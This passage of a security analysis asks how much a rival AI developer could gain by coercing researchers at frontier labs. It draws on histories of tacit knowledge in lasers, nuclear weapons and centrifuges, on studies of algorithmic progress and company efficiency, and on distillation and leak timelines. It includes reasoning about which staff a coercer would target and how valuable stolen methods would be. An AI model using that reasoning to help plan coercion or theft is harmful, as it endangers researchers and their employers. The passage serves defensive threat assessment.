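Often, though, the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to meet that standard could not do it. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it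 to run, and gave up without finding out why.

Collins warned that the case was untypical because the field was new and the work was experimental. The case also includes evidence that talented outsiders can do without a source. A British government laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, though neither seems to have thought of the simpler one. The gap can last much longer. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

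*Knowing Machines* describes a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons, which MacKenzie reached with another sociologist, Graham Spinardi. They interviewed American bomb designers and compared the histories of several national programmes. The dates below are MacKenzie's.

| Programme | Start | First test | What its designers had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
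| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's diagram and detailed description of the US bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | The memories of staff who had worked on the US bomb |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known contact with bomb designers |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some shredded but legible Soviet notes |

The British bomb programme is the best test of how much people can reproduce from memory when they are willing. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, and had to leave their written records there when collaboration ended. Back in Britain, they helped to compile a working manual from memory, in the hope of duplicating the American bomb without repeating all the work. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had also taken papers out. They could list the components and explain the principle clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium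 would not corrode, and they had to redo experiments whose numerical results they had left behind. Blocks of high explosive shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. By early 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon.

Britain took five years to build a bomb, longer than the Manhattan Project, and France took about as long without such a manual. The comparison is crude, partly because France started eight years later, when more of the physics was public. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States, and its weapons team had trouble getting other government bodies to release skilled staff. The British changed the design twice, partly because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. All these programmes also had to produce uranium or plutonium, so the totals don't show how long the design alone would have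 taken. Still, if what 20 people remembered had removed most of the work, Britain should have finished noticeably sooner.

MacKenzie's interviews suggest that the manual lacked knowledge designers gain through years of work. By the late 1980s American designers had programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, yet they said a new designer with the right physics training needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and could not. Test results almost never matched predictions exactly, and a prediction within 25% of the measured yield counted as pretty good.

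Many of these designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement that only testing could teach. MacKenzie acknowledges this but adds that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious objection is that most of the designers had worked only on highly refined weapons, which leave little margin for error. Cruder bombs tolerate more error, and as far as MacKenzie could establish, every country after the United States succeeded with its first test. Acquiring tacit knowledge seems to have taken these programmes time and staff without stopping any of them.

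### Small teams that needed little help

By contrast, Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign assistance or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the paper, counts 21 programmes and says that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

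Kemp describes how, after Zippe's success in Virginia, the US Atomic Energy Commission paid Union Carbide to find out how easily another country could do the same. Within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component in-house and had run a cascade at 80% efficiency, according to the National Security Archive. This showed that a few competent engineers could turn a known design into a small working system, including the part that Zippe had not supplied. But the team drew on the Soviet design, so its success does not show that it could have managed without him.

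The same doubt applies to other programmes that count as independent. Wellerstein notes that Zippe's progress reports from Virginia, with diagrams and photographs, seem to have been unclassified. A team that never met a foreign expert could still have taken its starting idea from reports like these.

In 1964, Union Carbide analysts estimated that some technical knowledge of US work would save two or three years for a country that could develop a centrifuge plant on its own. A highly industrial country would need five years instead of eight, and a country with limited industry would need seven instead of nine. A non-industrial country could not develop a plant alone, but might do so in about nine years with the same knowledge, foreign advisers and imported equipment. These were forecasts, and the firm's 1960 estimates had been quite different.

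Experienced people still helped when a programme was struggling. Iraq started a secret centrifuge project in 1987 but floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped it build and test a modified version of an old European design by January 1991, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in Physics Today.

MacKenzie and Kemp disagree less than they seem to, because they studied machines that give very different feedback. A centrifuge is small and fairly cheap, so a team can run one until it fails, examine it and build another. A nuclear test is rare and destroys the instruments closest to the blast. It yields mostly totals, which designers can't use to determine which of several theories is right. Collins's laser was cheap to test, but a builder could learn little from a failed laser about why it didn't work. A remembered description was most useful where the recipient could find out quickly,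 and in some detail, what was wrong with an attempt.

### What carries over to AI

AI research is more like the centrifuge than the bomb in this respect. A training run produces a measurement at every step, and engineers can stop it, inspect it and change one setting at a time. Small runs are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. Identical copies are also much easier to make. Two copies of a program match character for character, whereas the British group could not tell how its failed laser differed from the original. A coerced researcher speaking from memory doesn't hand over a program, so the recipient still has to write one, but public code and coding agents can supply much of what Slater and Zippe had to bring with them.

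Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, distinguish the bodily skill of building and handling equipment from other tacit knowledge. AI researchers also need less of this skill than the people who made electrodes, crucibles and explosive castings, who needed a great deal. A language model's training method requires very little of it, although the technicians who keep a large computing cluster running do need practical experience.

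The largest training runs are closer to nuclear tests, because even a rich developer can attempt only a few and its staff build up judgement about them slowly. A recipient that has never completed such a run would be like the British team, which had a list of components but no crucible. A recipient that already trains large models would be more like Beams's laboratory, which had almost everything it needed except the few ideas that Zippe remembered.

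The history also suggests that a well-informed coercer would choose someone with hands-on experience. Brown's Scotsmen and Collins's go-betweens knew what the machine looked like but had not made one work. An engineer who has run the method and seen it fail would probably be a better source than an executive or security officer who has read the documents. The engineer may also be less famous and less well protected.

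Slater and Zippe worked on site until the job was done, and the British scientists were building a bomb for their own country. Someone under threat, by contrast, answers questions in short, secret meetings and has reason to say no more than each question requires. The Germans on Gorodomlya were available to their captors every day, but what they had learned in Germany was already becoming outdated, and their captors kept them out of newer work. A coerced AI researcher who stays in their job is harder to reach than they were but keeps learning new secrets.

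## How much frontier capability depends on secret methods

A rival with plenty of chips but poor methods might catch up with the leaders by learning their methods from a coerced researcher, but a rival that trails because it has fewer chips would still trail after learning them.

Researchers measure shortages of computing power and of efficient methods on one scale, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose the leading developer trains on 100 units of computing power. A rival has ten units, and its methods need three times as much computing power to reach the same result. The rival's effective compute is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3 units, which is a thirtieth of the leader's. If a researcher discloses the leader's methods and the rival gets them to work, its effective compute rises to ten units. Tripling its stock of chips would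 have had the same effect, and the rival still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute. The same disclosure would bring a rival with 100 units of computing power level with the leader.

These gaps also translate into time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods yield a roughly threefold gain each year, while computing power for frontier training grows roughly fivefold. Together, these increase the leaders' effective compute about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold gap is about 15 months and a ten-fold gap about ten, so the disclosed recipe would save the rival about five months.

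The threefold figure is uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, collects the published estimates for pretraining, and their error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, but it measures the falling cost of matching a capability that some model already has. A follower can do that partly by learning from existing models, which a pioneer can't. Estimates that agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that, of three well-known figures of about three- or fourfold a year, two concern the cost of training and the third the cost of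 running a finished model.

These figures include published methods as well as secret ones, so they don't measure the contribution of secrets alone. Measuring what a company's private knowledge is worth requires comparing companies.

### What 809 models reveal about company secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made that comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

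log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field. The company effect captures what makes one developer's models consistently better than others trained on the same compute at about the same time. Ten large developers each have their own company effect, and the rest are grouped by size. The remainder is specific to each model. A company effect of *d* corresponds to a compute multiple of 10^(*d*/0.79), so Microsoft's effect of 1.41 means its models are about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers.

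Mertens and colleagues conclude that company effects explain 14–18% of the differences in performance across models, although the share reaches 34% in some narrower samples. At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They base this range on the best models at the start and end of the period. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute.

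These percentages understate how useful secrets would be to a thief. If a developer's compute grows 5,000-fold while a secret recipe triples its efficiency, the recipe accounts for only 11% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. But a rival that stole the recipe and couldn't buy more chips would still triple its efficiency.

On the other hand, the study's 61-fold difference in efficiency among smaller models exaggerates the value of secrets, because it compares the most efficient companies with small developers, many of which have little money or experience. "Secret sauce" is also a broader category here than RAND's algorithmic insights. It includes skilled engineering, access to a stronger model as a teacher, and good datasets, which a researcher can't recite under threat.

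The published coefficients allow a more useful comparison, between a secretive American leader and a Chinese rival. Across all 809 models, OpenAI's effect is 0.805 and DeepSeek's is 0.282, which implies that OpenAI used compute about 4.6 times as efficiently. The same calculation gives 1.9 when the sample contains only large developers, and 4.2 for the larger half of those developers' models. The threefold advantage in the example above is therefore realistic, but it could easily be wrong, because the standard error on OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect and the compute figures for the biggest closed models are outsiders' estimates. OpenAI's advantage over Meta is even less certain, because the estimate is about twofold in the full sample and 31-fold among the larger models.

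Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a large developer's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap may arise because the models were built for different purposes. But a coercer would ask for the recipe behind the best model, which could give a much larger advantage than the company's average.

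The study has other limits that matter for secrets. It relies mainly on one test, though a second test, of mathematics, gave similar results, with company secrets playing a somewhat larger part. Each company has one fixed effect for the whole period, so if OpenAI discovered a trick in 2024, part of the benefit would be counted as specific to its later models rather than to the company. The study uses the usual compute estimate of six operations per weight per token, which leaves out failed experiments and the compute used to train any larger teacher model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the study's example of an efficient small model, by cutting down a bigger model and training what was left to imitate it, but the count excludes the bigger model's compute.

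The study's end date matters most because the last frontier model in its data, GPT-4.5, made poor use of its compute by OpenAI's own standards. GPT-5, released later in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a post listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Ending the study with GPT-5 would probably have reduced the share of progress attributed to compute. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

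### A few ideas made most of the difference

Comparing years instead of companies gives much larger numbers. In 2024 Ho and other researchers analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, the source of the common figure of threefold a year. Parker Whitfill later objected that their model treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled. He argued that relaxing this assumption could lower the growth rate by as much as ninefold, and Ho has called the objection potentially devastating.

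In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without improvements such as newer ways of encoding word order or adjusting the weights, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half. Together, all the improvements, including the move to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the individual savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements overlap. A coerced researcher's list of ten useful tricks would therefore save less compute than the tricks' individual savings imply, especially for a recipient that already uses some of them.

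Even after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still below 100-fold. They then checked whether some improvements save more compute as training runs get bigger, by comparing transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the largest runs of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

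| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From an older rule for balancing model size and data to the Chinchilla ratio | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and the remaining gap may come from better data, errors in the trend or many small improvements. Epoch AI also notes that the results are extrapolated to about 10²³ operations, while the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ and the LSTMs fewer than 10¹⁷. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the measured difference in slope by 25% in either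 direction.

The best ideas help most when the recipient has a lot of compute. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress up to 2023 could amount to only a 20-fold gain in efficiency. A criminal group or a small state would therefore gain far less from the transformer than a government with large data centres. This is reassuring for a developer concerned about coercion, because it means there are few recipients to worry about.

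The other consequence is worse for developers, because the transformer's attention mechanism and the Chinchilla ratio are also the two insights a researcher could most easily pass on in one conversation. If future progress follows the same pattern, most of the value of a company's secrets may be in the few that are easiest to remember. Google's researchers published both ideas, so neither shows what happens when a company keeps such an idea to itself. But a rival that learned the ratio before publication could have made its largest training runs several times more efficient without buying more chips.

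It is difficult for both the coercer and the company's security team to tell in advance which ideas will help in large training runs. An idea that helps only at that scale may look mediocre in the cheap experiments that a recipient would use to check a coerced account. The most valuable thing a researcher could add is that the company tried the idea at full scale and it worked, a result that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to learn but can be disclosed in one sentence.

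Much of the progress may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it did. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han warn against concluding that recipes matter little. Many improvements to models were meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure, and careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

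If data is the more important ingredient, coercion gets a rival less, because nobody can memorise trillions of words. But some of the gain from data came from how developers select text. For instance, one of the best recent datasets relies on a program trained to predict which pages will improve a model. A researcher can describe such a filter in a few minutes, and the rival can apply it to its own copy of the web. Text that a company has bought, commissioned or generated is harder to replace.

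### Reinforcement learning and limits that compute cannot lift

The studies above deal mostly with pretraining, but many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months OpenAI's models improved only through post-training and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the pretraining compute.

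At first this improvement took little compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A rival that had learned the method a year early could have made a large gain with little extra compute. Developers have since used far more compute for this stage. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so a rival that learns the method now also needs the chips to use it at that scale.

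Khatri and colleagues also studied which reinforcement-learning methods keep improving as a developer spends more. They used over 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly to train a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They describe its pass rate R after an amount of compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate and A the ceiling that it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Most of the choices they tested, such as how to average results or order the problems, mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. A few changed the ceiling itself.

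One of these was a small fix to how probabilities are calculated. The program that generates a model's answers and the program that trains the model calculate them slightly differently, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the mismatch. Doing the final step of the calculation at higher numerical precision in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without the fix, a developer using that recipe could not reach a pass rate of 0.55 on these problems, however many chips it used. With the fix, a model that started at 0.30 would reach 0.55 at about four times C_mid if B were 1.

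This undermines the idea of effective compute, which depends on a developer always being able to make up for worse methods by using more compute. When a method raises a ceiling, its value can't be expressed as a multiple of compute. An engineer could explain some of these methods, such as the precision fix, in one sentence. However, the ceilings are projections from fitted curves, and a larger model or different data would also raise them, so a developer without the fix would have other ways to improve.

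The Chinese company MiniMax identified the precision problem and published its fix, which Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, adopted. Their best recipe combined only existing methods. It took them 400,000 hours to find out which methods work together at scale, since some that do best in small tests fall behind in large ones. A frontier developer's staff will know many unpublished results like this, and outsiders can't tell how much better the developer's recipes are than the public ones.

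### Whether a stolen method could close the gap

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating methods as decisive in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that stealing American algorithmic secrets could help China as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Until about 2022 companies published most of their advances, so everyone improved together. The leading companies then stopped publishing, and Aschenbrenner expected their methods to pull far ahead of everyone else's unless the methods leaked. He also predicted that a shortage of data would limit the gains from enlarging models alone, and that anyone without the next breakthrough, perhaps in reinforcement learning, would be stuck.

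The estimate of ten- to 100-fold follows from Aschenbrenner's assumptions that better methods bring a gain of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, and that American companies would be years ahead by default. At that rate, a two-year lead gives ten-fold, a four-year lead gives 100-fold, and a six-month lead gives only 1.8-fold. The disagreement is therefore more about how long a company can keep its methods to itself than about their value.

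Reasoning models are the best test of the prediction so far. Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be the next big step, and OpenAI was the first to take it. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several other developers followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. It estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and, much more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Knowing that the approach worked seems to have been enough to get other companies started. Coercing a researcher into describing o1 before its release would have saved a rival some months, but rivals could build reasoning models without doing so.

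Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of how good methods can offset a shortage of hardware. They also explain that the famously low cost it reported, $5.6 million, covered only the final training run of its V3 model and left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek therefore had the means to test its ideas, which someone who stole them would ordinarily lack. In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, although that excludes R1, the reasoning model that made it famous.

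Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that one method can improve many generations of models, so the threefold gain in the example at the start of this section would apply to every run the rival made until something better replaced the method. The tenfold gap in chips would remain, though, because the leader benefits from the same method in each generation and keeps its larger budget.

Ho also wrote an Epoch AI essay that argues from that gap in chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho points out that a method that helps both sides equally leaves a ten-fold gap unchanged. Companies with less compute can copy the leaders, but the leaders can copy them back, especially when they publish their models. Even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train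 a model with it, and the rival would move on in the meantime. Ho concludes that copying methods probably can't make up for a ten-fold shortage of compute, though he doesn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

The point about copying in both directions applies less well to coercion. Only the coercer gains, because the leader already has the method its researcher discloses and the coercer can keep its own methods secret. In the example, this asymmetry narrows the rival's gap from 30-fold to ten-fold. Ho's argument explains why the gap doesn't narrow further.

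A researcher's knowledge could also free some of the rival's compute. According to Epoch AI, developers use most of their compute for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more for experiments than for final training runs. Suppose a rival uses 60% of its compute for experiments and 40% for the final run. If a source inside a leading company told the rival which ideas had failed, and this halved the compute it needed for experiments, it could use 70% for the final run. The run would then be 1.75 times larger on the same chips, in addition to any improvement in the recipe.

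Aschenbrenner and Ho mostly have different recipients of the secrets in mind. A state with nearly as much compute as the leaders trails them mainly in methods, so a few coerced conversations could let it catch up. The same conversations might save a state with a tenth as much compute several months. Chinese developers are currently closer to the second case, partly because of American limits on chip exports. Ho thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is unsure about the longer run. If it does narrow, each secret will become more valuable to a Chinese rival.

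### Learning from the model instead of the researcher

Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, also lets a rival learn from a leading developer without involving its staff. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model against its terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's counts totaled at least 44.8 million exchanges by October, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security. Most of the increase came from accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba.

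Distillation can work with surprisingly little material. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They did not need to know how OpenAI had trained o1.

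Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of skills, and much more so for narrow ones. The broad gain is about as large as the gain from the secret recipe in the example, and a rival can get it without the diplomatic risk of threatening a foreign engineer. Rivals therefore have less reason to coerce anyone where distillation works.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. According to SCSP, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones on a broad index of capabilities by about 26 points in September 2023, about three in January 2025 and about nine by November 2025.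 SCSP cautions that such scores can't separate the effect of distillation from China's own progress.

Distillation gives a rival a model's behaviour but not the method that produced it. Smaller student models also perform worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion weights trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A company that wants to surpass the teacher model still has to do its own reinforcement learning, which requires the kind of knowledge that researchers carry in memory. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

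A developer can also prevent distillation by keeping its strongest models for itself or for selected customers. A rival then has no answers to copy and may not even know that a new method exists. The people who built the model would be among the few remaining sources for that method, so preventing distillation may make a company's own researchers more attractive targets.

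## How long a research secret stays valuable

Threatening a researcher only speeds up something that might have happened anyway. The recipient might have found the method in its own experiments, hired someone who knew it, or read about it in a paper. Coercion gains the time between the forced disclosure and the first of these events:

gain = (independent discovery or ordinary leakage, whichever comes first) − disclosure

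Each term is a date, counted in months from when the developer found the method. Suppose a coerced researcher describes the method to the recipient in month 1. Otherwise, the recipient would have learned it through a leak in month 5, and its own researchers would have found it in month 9. The gain is 5 − 1 = 4 months, because the leak would have come first. If a new recruit would have brought the method in month 2, the gain is only 2 − 1 = 1 month. If the leak comes before the disclosure, the coercer gains nothing.

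A company that blocks the easier ways of learning its secrets should expect more pressure on its staff. If it stops them gossiping, and so delays the leak from month 2 to month 5, it quadruples what a coercer stands to gain. Stopping the gossip is still worthwhile, because the rival then has to wait three more months or take the risk of threatening someone.

How soon a coercer obtains a secret depends on how well prepared it is. It has to learn that the secret exists, work out who knows it and find something to threaten them with. If that takes six months, the method in the first example will already have leaked. A coercer that already has leverage over someone at the developer can act at once, and can ask for each new method as the developer finds it, gaining time with each one.

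Nobody knows in advance when the recipient would have found the method itself or learned it from a leak, and having both routes shortens the time it can expect to gain from a disclosure. Suppose that, counting from the disclosure, the recipient would have waited eight months on average to find the method and four for a leak. Suppose also that the two events are independent and that each has a constant chance of happening at any moment until it does. The average wait for whichever comes first is 1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/4), or about 2.7 months. This is less than four months because the recipient's own researchers would sometimes find the method before it leaked.

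The formula also assumes that a coerced account is as useful as a leak. If engineers would need three months to build the method with a new recruit's help but five months from a frightened person's description, the gain falls from four months to two. The gain can also shrink if the method becomes obsolete. Some insights give an advantage for years, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say others do so for only weeks. If the recipient would have had a better method by month 3, the stolen one helps for only two months.

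RAND uses a rate of progress at which training becomes roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, knowing all of a leader's methods four months early would make training about 1.4 times as efficient, and knowing them one month early would make it about 1.1 times as efficient. These are averages, and a single breakthrough can be worth much more.

### How soon rivals found methods for themselves

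Reasoning models are the best-documented recent case. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, date OpenAI's internal work on them, under the name Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, about ten months later, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a little over four months after that. Epoch AI mentions a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

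Suppose a rival as quick as DeepSeek had forced a description of Q* out of an OpenAI researcher in December 2023. With the same four months of work, it would have had a reasoning model in April 2024, nine months before R1. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Nine months at the faster rate instead of the slower one would have added about six points, compared with the roughly eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

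Nine months is close to an upper limit. In December 2023 the researcher would have been describing unfinished work, and OpenAI itself needed most of a year to turn it into a product. Some of the faster progress also came from the extra computing power developers put into reinforcement learning.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took a little longer to copy. A small academic team came close within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI. The team knew the general design, but not the specific architecture, training tricks or loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training). Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much computing power for training.

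DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published theirs. Someone who had coerced a DeepMind researcher one month after the earlier release would therefore have gained six months at most, even on the last ten points of accuracy, which the academics had not reached on their own.

People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the compute-optimal ratio of data to model size when DeepMind published it, though it is not public how long they had known. Those two companies would have gained nothing by forcing it out of a DeepMind researcher, while a company that otherwise learned it from the paper would have gained all the time between DeepMind's discovery and publication. DeepMind could not easily have known which rivals already had the ratio, because those that did kept quiet about it.

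These cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. All three methods became public, and outsiders can't measure how long a secret lasts while its developer is still keeping it. With o1 and AlphaFold 2, the rivals also started from a public demonstration that the method worked.

### How methods leak without coercion

Such a demonstration helps rivals make the same discovery independently and sooner, even if the developer explains nothing. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company makes a breakthrough and others realise that they can do it too and put more effort into it. The effect applies only to insights that outsiders can notice. RAND contrasts reasoning models, which are easy to notice, with subtle training tricks that leave no obvious signature. Such tricks can stay secret for longer because rivals may not know they exist.

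Job moves transfer the most detail about a method, because the new employee can stay until it works. Researchers move between large and small developers in both directions, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Fewer probably move to China, since most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A Chinese developer may therefore wait longer for a useful recruit than a company in San Francisco, which would make coercion more valuable to it. Notice periods and non-compete terms can lengthen the wait for any developer.

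**Gossip** spreads faster but conveys less detail. Buck, who works outside the AI companies, says that researchers there occasionally volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. Some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and Buck often gets the best gossip about one company from friends at another. A rumour can easily reveal whether an approach works, but it is much less likely to include the full recipe. Gossip also spreads best among people who meet often, so it helps companies in the San Francisco Bay Area more than a laboratory in Beijing.

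Papers and open-weight models (models whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download) reach everyone at once. According to Buck and Anders, open-weight models reveal a lot about how developers train them, including their reinforcement learning. They reveal less about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A secret way of choosing data may therefore last longer than a secret model design.

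The more companies know a method, the sooner one of them is likely to reveal it. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept quiet about the compute-optimal ratio, they could not stop DeepMind from publishing it.

### What an insider knows ahead of everyone else

Buck and Anders tried to express an insider's advantage as a single number. Buck imagined choosing between a job at a frontier developer, with the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball showing everything Buck would otherwise know *n* months from now. Buck guesses that the two would be equally useful when *n* is 2.5. AI company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but Buck would like to see a proper survey.

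The number is a judgement about safety-relevant information, not about commercial secrets. Buck considered three areas of inside knowledge: safety work, the capabilities of new models, and algorithms and model designs. Buck rated algorithms and model designs least important, partly because few design changes have affected what researchers understand about the risks. A coercer trying to build a stronger model would care about them most, though.

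The comparison also starts from an unusually well-informed outsider, who talks to researchers at frontier developers all the time. An intelligence agency without such contacts would be further behind, so the same access would be worth more than 2.5 months to it. But an employee can read documents and ask colleagues questions throughout the job, while a coerced researcher may talk only once. Buck thinks that a technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't, so even a fully cooperative source would leave gaps.

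Despite those reservations, the estimate is some evidence about the formula. If an insider's knowledge gave a year or more of foresight, well-connected people would probably have noticed. Buck's guess and the replication times are both consistent with a typical secret giving a few months of foresight, and rare ones like Q* lasting much longer.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

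Several groups measure how far the followers trail by finding when a leading model first reached a follower's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Epoch AI uses its own. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's V4 model in five fields. Two other studies cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

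| Measure and date | Models that trail | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, from China | 93 days | Raschka |
| Broad index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Broad index, January to May 2026 | The best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
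| Broad index, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
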